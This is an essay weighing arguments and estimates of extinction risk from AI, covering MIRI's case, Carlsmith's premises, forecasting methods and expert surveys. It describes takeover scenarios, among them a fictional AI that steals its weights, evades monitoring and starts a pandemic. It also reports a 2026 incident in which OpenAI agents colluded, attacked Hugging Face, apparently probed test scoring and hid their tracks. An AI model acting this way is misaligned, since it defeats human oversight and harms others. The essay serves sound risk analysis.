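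An AI could seek power without killing everyone, but MIRI gives three reasons to think a superintelligence would do both. It might want the matter and energy that people need to survive. It might remove humans because they could build a rival superintelligence. Or it might disregard them and fill the planet with machinery whose waste heat would make Earth uninhabitable within months.

Transformer's *Book Review* objects that humans are superior to monkeys but still keep them around. Others appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that someone who is better at everything can still gain from trading with someone who is worse. MIRI replies that this argument fails when the stronger side gains more by taking over than by trading. For example, after the car was invented, people turned surplus horses into glue rather than continuing to trade with them.

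Christiano made a more serious objection in a 2023 online exchange with Soares. He argued that keeping humanity alive might take about a trillionth of a superintelligence's resources. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people spend far more than that on whims. So a system would need to care about us only very slightly to let us live. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a trace of something like kindness in an AI would be directed at living, free human beings, because so many other arrangements might satisfy it just as well.

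Neither side can settle this by experiment, and the step from takeover to extinction looks like the weakest in the argument. Whether that step holds matters less than it seems to, because a world in which machines kept only a few humans alive would still be an existential catastrophe. In 2023, Christiano estimated that only about half of AI takeovers would kill most people, and he was still alarmed.

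### 4. A superintelligence would win

As a lower limit on superhuman AI's abilities, MIRI suggests imagining a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people. Every week they would get through about two hundred years of thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army.

However, science takes more than thinking. Bacteria take time to grow and factories take time to build, no matter how clever the researcher is. MIRI concedes this, noting that a car a hundred times faster would not let anyone do the shopping a hundred times faster. But it argues that a very fast thinker would work like the designers of space probes, who simulate everything because each real test is so expensive, and would favour microbes or tiny machines, on which experiments are quick. Kraus accepts that this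 could speed up research a great deal, but doubts that a system only moderately smarter than people could easily invent the microscopic self-replicating factories that feature in the book.

Kraus also doubts that a superhuman AI would face only humans. By then there could be billions of other highly capable AI systems, and companies could use cheap ones to read everything a more powerful system writes. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to keep those systems on our side, so the systems might cooperate with one another and leave us out. In that reply, they assume that alignment has failed everywhere. If companies can align even some of their systems fairly well, a rogue superintelligence would have opponents much closer to its own level and would no longer be certain to win.

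### 5. The first failure allows no second attempt

Engineers usually make things safe by letting them fail and fixing what went wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will stop working once an AI system can kill everyone and resist correction. Every safety method must already work by then, but engineers can only test their methods while the system is too weak to do either. MIRI compares this to testing whether someone would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. A system that intended to seize control could behave perfectly until it had a real chance of succeeding.

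Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no sharp line between an AI that people can easily shut down and one that could take over the world. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down if it resisted, but it can't take over. They argue that AI systems will also pass through this middle range, and that people will be able to correct them as they go. In their view, this is how OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, without finding a general solution to alignment.

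Collier thinks the whole case for near-certainty depends on a fast takeoff, a rapid jump from below human ability to far above it, and notes that the book barely defends one. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years there. He told her that his argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, describes AI becoming superhuman "at more and more things" until it is superhuman at everything, which could happen slowly. The book's supplement compares AI systems to dragons that someone is raising as slaves. Once the dragons are fully grown, it makes little difference how long they took to grow.

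It could greatly affect what the keeper had learned by then. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks they can learn a lot from experiments and failures before it, and he expects AI systems to be very useful for alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The problem* estimated that a three-year period with systems near human level would make takeover about a third as likely.

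Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea of using AI to solve alignment. They argue that a system able to do it would already be too smart to trust, and that people couldn't tell its good proposals from its bad ones. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a system that is smart enough to have useful ideas and still reliably avoids killing anyone.

In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's Rob Bensinger objected that critics misstate the book, which he said treats present safety research as insufficient rather than irrelevant. The philosopher William MacAskill answered in the comments that he still couldn't see how anyone could be so sure it is insufficient, since researchers may have help from AI systems of roughly human ability and may find ways to buy extra time. He puts the risk at 1 to 10 percent, partly because he expects a gentler intelligence explosion, in which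 AI that has automated AI research makes three to five years of progress in one. He gives a 10 to 20 percent chance to a much larger one.

MacAskill has identified the part of the argument that most needs support and has the least. Alignment may well be as hard as Yudkowsky and Soares say, but to be 95 percent sure of extinction, one also has to be nearly certain that every partial safeguard will fail, including those not yet invented.

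### How everyone might die

The book spends three chapters on a story about an AI called Sable. It steals a copy of its own weights, runs the copy where nobody can monitor it, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Then it improves itself into a full superintelligence, invents microscopic factories that build copies of themselves, and covers the Earth with power plants. Kraus complains that the humans in the story are remarkably passive. Sable's makers do no real safety testing even though it can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and the pandemic lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI.

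Other scenarios are less elaborate:

- **Disease.** An AI system secretly spreads a biological weapon and later sets it off with a chemical spray, as in one scenario that the Hindustan Times describes. The killer could also be a person who used AI to design the pathogen.
- **Nuclear war.** An AI system tricks two nuclear powers into attacking each other. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, concluded in 2025 that existing safeguards ruled this out for the present, according to Gulf News, but that giving AI a part in launch decisions could change that.

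*AI 2027* also ends in extermination in one of its versions.

Proponents don't think the conclusion depends on any of these stories. Someone playing chess against Stockfish can be sure of losing without knowing which piece will deliver checkmate, and anyone who could predict all its moves would be as good as Stockfish. MIRI adds that a superintelligence could prepare many attacks at once, and only one would have to work. A detailed story is less likely than the general claim because any of its details could turn out differently, and refuting the story doesn't refute the general claim.

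The reasoning is valid, but it makes the claim hard to test or explain. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, admitted that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told Gulf News that the arguments were "sci-fi". The chess comparison also has a weakness, because we know that Stockfish wins only from seeing it repeatedly beat strong players, starting from equal positions in a game whose rules both sides know. A superintelligence would have no such record, and humanity would start with all the factories, laboratories and weapons.

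### The Hugging Face incident

For years the argument rested on analogies and small laboratory tests. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a site for sharing AI models. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability and were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's independent investigation, published that August, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents gained control of servers and tried to cover their tracks, according to the Hindustan Times.

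This is better evidence for premises 2 and 3 than anything in the book. OpenAI wanted agents that were good at hacking within a test, but they attacked a real company. They acquired resources and avoided detection, although nobody had given them a goal as ambitious as taking over the world. In November 2025 Barnett and colleagues wrote that people rarely if ever catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone. That is still true, but the attack is a large exception to the behaviour they found reassuring.

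The agents' apparent motive fits the critics' account better. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to find out how the test's scoring worked, an understandable goal that came directly from the task. Carlsmith had observed before the incident that AI systems misbehaved mostly in pursuit of goals that people could understand, such as finishing the job they had been given. The incident is therefore strong evidence of reckless persistence but weak evidence of alien long-term goals. A reckless system with much greater abilities could do terrible damage, whatever its motives.

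The incident also weakens Kraus's hope that many AI systems would check one another, because hundreds of agents joined in instead. But these agents all came from one company, so the incident is weaker evidence about whether systems from rival companies would collude. It is also weaker evidence about systems that developers had trained specifically to report wrongdoing.

The evidence on second attempts is mixed. People noticed the attack, OpenAI contained the agents, and it later paused some of its training, so this failure did allow correction. But the attack ended on 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, while OpenAI only worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the week's delay was survivable because the agents were too weak to do anything worse, and no incident that people survive can prove them wrong about that.

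## How do less certain people arrive at a number?

Few people who worry about AI are as sure as Yudkowsky and Soares. Those who find the argument plausible but not conclusive arrive at a percentage in different ways. Some split the scenario into steps and multiply the probabilities. Others do a much shorter calculation, argue only that nobody should be confident either way, or move their own estimate towards those of people they respect.

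### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joe Carlsmith wrote while working at Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power against our wishes would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that also make plans and understand how power would help them. He calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

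Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
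| 4. Some of these systems do seek power, causing more than about $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to 5 percent. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 percent.

Premises 3 and 5 lower the total most. Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power, but a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets. Developers can limit those circumstances, and lawsuits, regulators and their own safety give them reasons to be careful. On premise 5, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of humanity losing control of the world. He thought the situation would look dire by then, but that people might still bring it under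 control.

A reader who accepts four of Carlsmith's probabilities but puts premises 3 and 5 at 80 percent instead of 40 gets 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 21 percent. If she puts both at 10 percent, she gets 0.3 percent. Changing those two inputs changes her answer by a factor of 64. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, he got results from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. He also admitted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

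Companies now compete to sell AI agents, so most people would put premise 2 higher today than Carlsmith did in 2021. But even someone certain of premises 1 and 2, which concern whether anyone will build such systems, would get only 9.9 percent if they kept his other four numbers. His later figure of more than 10 percent therefore can't come from faster AI progress alone. He must also have become more worried about one of the later steps, or about dangers that the six premises leave out.

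Carlsmith's calculation stops at 2070 and leaves out people who use obedient AI systems to do something terrible. Even within his subject, he considered the product a lower bound, because someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or a system that didn't fully meet his definition might seek power anyway. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

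Rohin Shah, the safety researcher who helped revive the term p(doom), reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he put his own numbers into the six premises before looking at Carlsmith's numbers, and got 3 percent. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both men used the same premises, so any bias in them would have affected both answers.

### Bengio's shorter sum

Yoshua Bengio used fewer steps to reach his figure of about 20 percent in July 2023. He gave a 50 percent chance that AI would reach human-level ability within a decade, and a greater than 50 percent chance that AI systems, or people using them, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Multiplying the two gives more than 25 percent, so he must have also accounted for something else, perhaps the chance that people would survive or stop the attack.

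A sum this short is easy to argue with, because a critic can see at once whether she disagrees about the date or the danger. But the second number has to cover nearly everything in Carlsmith's premises 2 to 5, as well as deliberate misuse, and a person can say "more than half" without noticing how many separate things have to happen. Carlsmith gave this as a reason not to rely only on short versions. His own short version had three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and also came to about 5 percent. But he had tried to keep the two versions consistent, so the match is weak evidence that either is right.

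### Does multiplying steps push the answer down?

Yudkowsky thinks estimates like Carlsmith's tend to come out too low, and calls the mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". For example, in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him even odds at each, and got about a 2 percent chance of a nomination that Trump went on to win.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that people go wrong by not changing their minds enough from one step to the next. They are supposed to estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have already happened. A candidate who has survived three stages is stronger than he looked at the start. Similarly, a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage is probably one where alignment is hard and governments are slow, which should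 raise the probability that things get worse.

A made-up case shows how large the error can be. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and four things have to go wrong for a catastrophe. Each has a 90 percent chance of going wrong if alignment is hard and a 10 percent chance if it is easy. Someone who considers each step separately gives it a 50 percent chance, and multiplying the four together gives about 6 percent. The correct answer is about 33 percent. If alignment is hard, the chance of all four failures is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 percent. Alignment is hard only half the time, which reduces that to 33 percent, and the easy case adds almost nothing.

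Yudkowsky also thinks people shy away from very high probabilities, so anyone who adds enough steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Five steps at 80 percent each multiply to 33 percent, and ten multiply to 11 percent. The listed steps may not all be necessary, because the same disaster could happen in other ways.

Harms makes these criticisms in a reply to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who had estimated a 2.6 percent chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. The blogger listed five ways to escape:

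- There is a 10 percent chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents.
- If somebody does, there is a 70 percent chance that ordinary training makes them safe enough.
- If it doesn't, there is a 70 percent chance that better alignment methods will.
- If those fail too, there is a 60 percent chance that people notice a near miss and shut the systems down.
- If they don't, there is a 20 percent chance that AI can't defeat humanity anyway.

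The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 percent. He called this figure insanely high and put the risk from people misusing AI at another 8 percent.

Bentham's Bulldog denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy, since he had made each probability conditional on the earlier escapes failing. He also didn't think the steps were as closely linked as those in Trump's case, because a failure of alignment doesn't make it nearly certain that people will miss every warning. He argued that people also make the opposite mistake, accepting a long story without multiplying the probabilities of its parts, and that several controversial steps in an argument are a reason to doubt its conclusion.

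Harms was unconvinced, partly because the blogger had also defended his low total by taking an "outside view" of each step, meaning a general sense of how uncertain such things are. Harms showed that the same method can also make the risk look far too high. To survive a century, humanity has to survive every year of it. Someone who knows nothing about the year 2093 might think 99 percent a reasonable guess for humanity's chance of surviving it, but applying that guess to each of a hundred years gives a 63 percent chance of extinction.

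Both sides are right about the errors they describe. Multiplying the probabilities is sound, and if a catastrophe needs six things to happen, it can't be more likely than the least likely of them. Estimates go wrong when people assign the wrong probabilities to the steps or treat steps as necessary when they aren't.

Soares's own estimate shows this, because he got a very high number by the same method. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he replaced the probabilities in the three-premise version with 85, 95 and 95 percent, which gave 77 percent. He thought even that was probably too low, partly because of the fallacy and partly because some disasters wouldn't fit the premises.

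Carlsmith's 5 percent and Soares's 77 percent differ mainly because the two men disagreed about how hard alignment is and whether people could recover from a failure. Timelines explain little of the gap. If Carlsmith had adopted Soares's 85 percent for the first premise, which concerns timelines, and kept his own numbers for the others, his answer would have risen only to 6 percent. If he had adopted only Soares's figure for the last premise, that misaligned systems will disempower humanity, it would have risen to about 22 percent.

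Soares thought recovery was unlikely because he believed a system with good enough reasoning could go from harmless to overwhelming quite suddenly. He argued that someone who has worked out 90 percent of how microscopic machines would behave can't build machines with 90 percent of the effect. Carlsmith replied that most technology improves gradually. The first powered planes flew only hundreds of feet, and planes needed years of improvement before one could cross the Atlantic.

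### Many ways to fail, or many ways to be safe

Yudkowsky and Soares's deeper objection is that Carlsmith's model treats safety as the default outcome. They expect disaster unless certain things go right. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which six conditions must all hold for a catastrophe to happen, with an argument Soares published in July 2022, in which any one of several failures is enough to cause one.

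The answer can reverse depending on whether a person lists the steps to catastrophe or the steps to survival, even if they feel equally modest about every step in both cases. If a catastrophe needs five things to go wrong, each with an 80 percent chance, its probability is 33 percent. If survival needs five things to go right, each with an 80 percent chance, the probability of catastrophe is 67 percent.

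Harms lists several dangers not well covered by the five ways Bentham's Bulldog thinks humanity might escape catastrophe. One power-hungry system might hold humanity hostage with a weapon even if nearly all superintelligent systems were aligned. People might gradually lose influence to AI systems that outcompete them, without any rebellion. There may also be dangers nobody has thought of.

But a longer list of dangers doesn't necessarily mean a much higher total risk. Several of these dangers would occur in the same scenarios, so adding their probabilities would count those scenarios more than once. A good method for catching dishonest systems would also help against many kinds of failure, and humanity may need only one of several such methods to work. Soares's picture is right if each danger needs its own solution, but nobody has shown that it does.

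### Grace's counterarguments

However the steps are arranged, people still have to choose the probabilities. Some of the best-known reasons for choosing lower ones come from Katja Grace of AI Impacts. In October 2022 she published *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of what she considered gaps in the argument. As she set it out, the argument was that superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, that those goals will probably be bad, and that the future will then very likely be bad too.

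She doubted that useful systems would have to pursue goals in the dangerous sense. A system might do many goal-like things without directing everything it does towards a single outcome, much as people do. One answer appears in Soares's comments on Carlsmith, where he says he thinks any system that can design a complicated machine that works in the real world must be concentrating its thinking on results, which he would already call planning. Carlsmith was sympathetic but not fully persuaded, because squirrels store nuts for the winter but can't come up with other plans for surviving it. A system might likewise be competent in one area without ever working out that power would be useful.

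Grace also suggested that an AI system's values might end up close enough to ours. Yudkowsky had long argued that human values are fragile, so that getting one part wrong could ruin everything. Grace pointed to image generators, which had learned to produce human faces without anyone defining a face, and without omitting essential parts such as the nose. The usual reply is that producing a typical face is easier than searching for the most extreme example of something. A system that searches hard for whatever scores highest will find the places where its idea of a good outcome differs from ours.

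Harms also worries that an AI trained on people's approval will learn what they approve of, which may not be good. If slaveholders had trained an AI this way, he writes, it would have learned to argue for slavery. That is a serious problem, but a different danger from an AI that aimed to kill everyone.

On power, Grace argued that humans didn't come to dominate the planet through individual intelligence alone, and that AI agents might not be far superior to people with good software. Soares answers that better thinking can do things that more thinking can't. He says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours from six-year-olds. Carlsmith found this more convincing than the example of the microscopic machines. The comparison shows that a large gap in ability would be decisive, but not that such a gap will open before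 people have comparable AI systems on their side.

Her most memorable objection is that the same argument would apply to corporations, which can do things no individual can and pursue goals that don't quite match what people want, yet haven't destroyed the world. The natural reply, which appears in Carlsmith's report from the year before, is that corporations are still limited by human abilities and guided by human values, while a company made entirely of AI systems would be neither.

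Grace's objections are strongest against near-certainty. None of them gives a reason to think the risk is close to zero, and several depend on claims about what might be true, which are enough to lower an estimate of 95 percent but not to support one of 1 percent. Someone who accepted most of her objections could reasonably end up near Carlsmith's original numbers.

### Setting bounds

People who don't trust any of these calculations can still argue that some answers are too confident. Holden Karnofsky did this by putting the chance of an AI takeover between 10 and 90 percent. He based the range on a "nearcast", a scenario in which transformative AI soon arrives in a world much like today's. He chose this scenario because it is easier to think about than the distant future, but he still found the question hard. Jan Leike, another leading alignment researcher, gave the same range in 2023.

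This method is appealing because people don't have to say exactly how hard alignment is, only that the arguments on both sides are too weak to settle the question. The range is also precise enough for some decisions, since even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a large effort to prevent it.

But ignorance doesn't automatically put a probability between 10 and 90 percent. Nobody knows what the next century's most popular sport will be, and it would be absurd to give every candidate at least 10 percent. Carlsmith had a similar doubt about his own scenario. It seemed to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are usually wrong. A figure below 10 percent is reasonable if AI takeover is one odd possibility among a great many, but it needs a good explanation if takeover is what normally happens when someone builds agents far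 more capable than themselves. Karnofsky's bounds are most persuasive to people who can't decide between those two descriptions.

They also apply only to the nearcast. Someone who accepts his lower bound but sees a 30 percent chance of transformative AI arriving under those conditions is committed to only a 3 percent risk from that scenario.

### Borrowing other people's numbers

Many people rely at least partly on deference, which means moving their estimate towards other people's, as Hinton did to reach his 10 to 20 percent. The result depends on the method of averaging. Suppose two equally well-informed friends say 1 percent and 50 percent. The ordinary average is about 26 percent. Some forecasters prefer to average the odds, by multiplying them together and taking the square root. The friends' odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, which gives about 1 to 10, or 9 percent. This result is lower because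 averaging odds gives more weight to the confidence needed to say 1 percent, whereas the alarmed friend's estimate dominates the ordinary average.

Doubt also changes low estimates proportionally more than high ones. If someone at 1 percent decides there is a one-in-ten chance that the people saying 30 percent are right, her estimate should rise to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or about 4 percent, roughly four times her original figure. If someone at 30 percent gives the same chance to the people saying 1 percent, his estimate falls only to about 27 percent. A person therefore needs to be very sure of her reasoning, not just her conclusion, to keep an estimate well below 1 percent while respecting people who say 30.

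Harms makes a similar point about Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger who is much less worried than several people he respects. Harms thinks the blogger's own standards should put him closer to the philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimate is about 10 percent.

It is harder to know how much to defer to Yudkowsky and Soares. Harms, who shares their pessimism, says it comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none. He thinks a non-expert who finishes their book just as pessimistic is probably making a mistake. If so, the book alone can't justify their confidence, and readers have to judge how much of the failure to find a solution is due to the difficulty of the problem and how much to the methods MIRI tried.

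Choosing whom to consult can matter more than averaging their estimates. Carlsmith noted that he talked about AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues, nearly all of whom had become so because they were already worried about it. He tried to allow for this in his estimate but found it difficult. People with the right credentials also disagree, so consulting only them doesn't remove the problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of forecasting methods drafted mainly by language models under the researchers' direction, concludes that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often judge the risk very differently. Someone who defers to a single respected colleague could end up with almost any estimate, depending on which colleague she asks.

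## What do surveys and forecasting tournaments find?

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's group in Berkeley, has questioned thousands of AI researchers across four surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each time, the median answer was at least a 5 percent chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something similarly bad. Estimates in other studies range from under half a percent to about 50 percent, largely because the studies questioned different people or asked about different outcomes.

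### The 2023 survey

In October 2023 Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in the past year, which was everyone it could find contact details for. About 15 percent, or 2,778 people, responded. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, and the team paid respondents $50.

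The survey included two kinds of question about catastrophe. One asked respondents to assume that somebody eventually builds "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other question had three wordings, and each person received one at random. The table shows the results for all four versions, from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

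| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Share saying at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the first, but within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
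| The chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is their total divided by the number of people. For the first wording, the mean was 16.2 percent, more than three times the median of 5 percent. Five people who answered 0, 1, 5, 15 and 60 percent would produce the same two figures. If the most worried of them answered 100 percent instead, the mean would rise to about 24 percent but the median would still be 5. The median is a better guide to what an ordinary researcher thinks, and the high mean shows that some researchers are very worried. People also cite a mean of 14.4 percent, usually for the version with the 100-year limit.

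Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that when the results came out in January 2024, the headlines all reported some version of a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But the survey question also covered disempowerment. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the 5 percent is for literal extinction, though it sees some evidence that the share is low. For example, some respondents described other disasters in their open-ended answers.

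Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad one. The team also asked 671 of the respondents about other people's concerns over future AI risks, and 55 percent said that misunderstandings of AI research explained those concerns to a large extent or almost entirely. A researcher can think the public worries about the wrong things and still see a real danger, but citing this survey as evidence that the whole field is alarmed would be misleading.

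### How wording moves the answers

The median for the second wording was twice as high as for the first. It should have been lower, because losing control of AI systems is only one way that AI could ruin humanity's future. A dictator with perfectly obedient AI systems might be another.

This difference is smaller than it looks. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 percent as soon as half of them say 10 or more. With the first wording, 47 percent did, compared with 51 percent with the second, a difference that could be due to chance. But respondents clearly didn't give the narrower danger a much lower probability, perhaps because a disaster is easier to picture when the question names a cause.

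The format of the question mattered more. When people had to split 100 percent among five outcomes, their mean for "extremely bad" was 9 percent, compared with 16.2 percent for the first wording. For the five-way question, they had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which should have raised the figure if it had any effect. Having to divide the total among good, neutral and bad outcomes probably lowered it.

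Forecast dates are just as sensitive to how the question is asked. Some respondents named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50 percent chance of being possible, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied that the chance would reach 50 percent in 34 years.

The researchers who ran the 2022 forecasting tournament found the most extreme wording effect. According to AI Impacts, they gave one group examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's extinction estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million.

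Grace doubts that her respondents say 5 percent when they mean something as small as 0.0001 percent, because anyone who meant that and wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1. She also points out that people who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines give similar or slightly higher answers, when they should give much lower ones if reflection exposed the mistake. These are good reasons to think the typical respondent doesn't consider the risk negligible, but weaker reasons to take the number literally, since a respondent may say "5 percent" to mean that something is unlikely but she can't rule it out.

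The people who report a forecast can also misstate what it means. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now has a standing panel of experts, whom it asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 percent. The institute first presented this as the probability of the scenario, then corrected the text after criticism, according to a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*. The two measures differ because an expert could be certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose that description and also be certain that those panelists will be wrong.

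### The December 2024 survey

AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, describes them in detail. The team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10 percent. It then excluded people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 responses. On the general question, the first wording in the table, the median rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent, and the mean rose from 16.2 to 18.3 percent.

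The doubling is largely another effect of round numbers. With all three wordings combined, 51 percent of the 2024 respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. The 2023 figure works out at about 47 percent. Respondents were somewhat more worried than before, but the two-point rise in the mean is a fairer measure of the change. Even that comparison is uncertain because the response rate fell by a third.

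Researchers also disagree with one another far more than either average suggests. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles for 2024 as 1, 10 and 25 percent, so a quarter of respondents were at or below 1 percent and another quarter were at or above 25. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, and a non-expert will indeed find no consensus to defer to. But the quartiles rule out the claim that almost every respondent thinks the risk is negligible.

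Most of them were more worried about other risks than about extinction. Asked about the next thirty years, 83 percent said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Fewer than half said the same about either of two scenarios in which powerful AI systems have the wrong goals. Portfolio also mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 percent of whom named existential risk as their main concern. This is apparently the 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which AI Impacts criticises for its 4 percent response rate. The two results are compatible, because someone can think there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and still worry more about something she sees every day.

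Respondents also disagreed about whether AI progress should slow down. AI Impacts asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-four percent chose a faster rate, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. The share who chose "much slower" had risen from 5 to 9 percent since 2023. Respondents gave all these answers nineteen months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the results don't reflect researchers' reactions to it.

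### The 2022 tournament

Grace's team didn't test its respondents' forecasting ability. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, by contrast, included superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions, as well as specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and existential risk in general.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, explaining their reasoning and trying to persuade one another. Forecasting contests ordinarily reward accuracy, but the organisers could not reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction by 2100, so for the long-range questions they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but it may also draw them towards what they expect others to believe.

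Each group's median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 appears in the summary by Grace and colleagues:

- Superforecasters: 0.38 percent
- Nuclear and biological specialists: 2 percent
- AI specialists: 3 percent
- General existential-risk specialists: 4.75 percent

The AI specialists' figure was about eight times the superforecasters', but the size of that gap is uncertain because the expert groups were small. There were 59 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biology combined, and only 15 general existential-risk specialists. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the medians overlap slightly, at 0.49 to 10 percent for the AI specialists and 0.10 to 0.75 percent for the superforecasters. The superforecasters' record on short-range questions is a reason to take them seriously, but it doesn't show that they can forecast events eighty years away.

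The AI specialists' 3 percent may be consistent with the 5 percent in AI Impacts' surveys, because the tournament question covered only extinction, and only by 2100. Someone who gives a 5 percent chance to extinction or permanent disempowerment, and thinks half of such outcomes would kill everyone, should give extinction 2.5 percent. But no plausible adjustment of this kind would raise the superforecasters' estimates to those of typical AI researchers, let alone doomers.

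The vast majority of forecasts from the institute's newer expert panel also fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Only about half of the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts. The rest comes from each expert's own uncertainty, so the experts are less firmly divided than their range of answers suggests.

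### Catastrophes short of extinction

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 AI experts, conducted in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. About a fifth of the people invited through trackable channels completed the study. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause a catastrophe within five years. If governments and companies carried on as they were, the average estimate was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24. The highest was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons design and hacking.

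These probabilities are much higher than the tournament's, but they are for much smaller disasters. A catastrophe in this study meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Carlsmith estimates that Hurricane Katrina alone would pass the financial threshold. The experts could also count damage that has no price, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The 24 probabilities should not be added together, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon, for instance, would fit at least two of them.

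The experts gave lower estimates when they assumed practical safeguards were in place. Only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10 percent, though all stayed above 5 percent. Someone could agree with all these estimates and still think extinction very unlikely.

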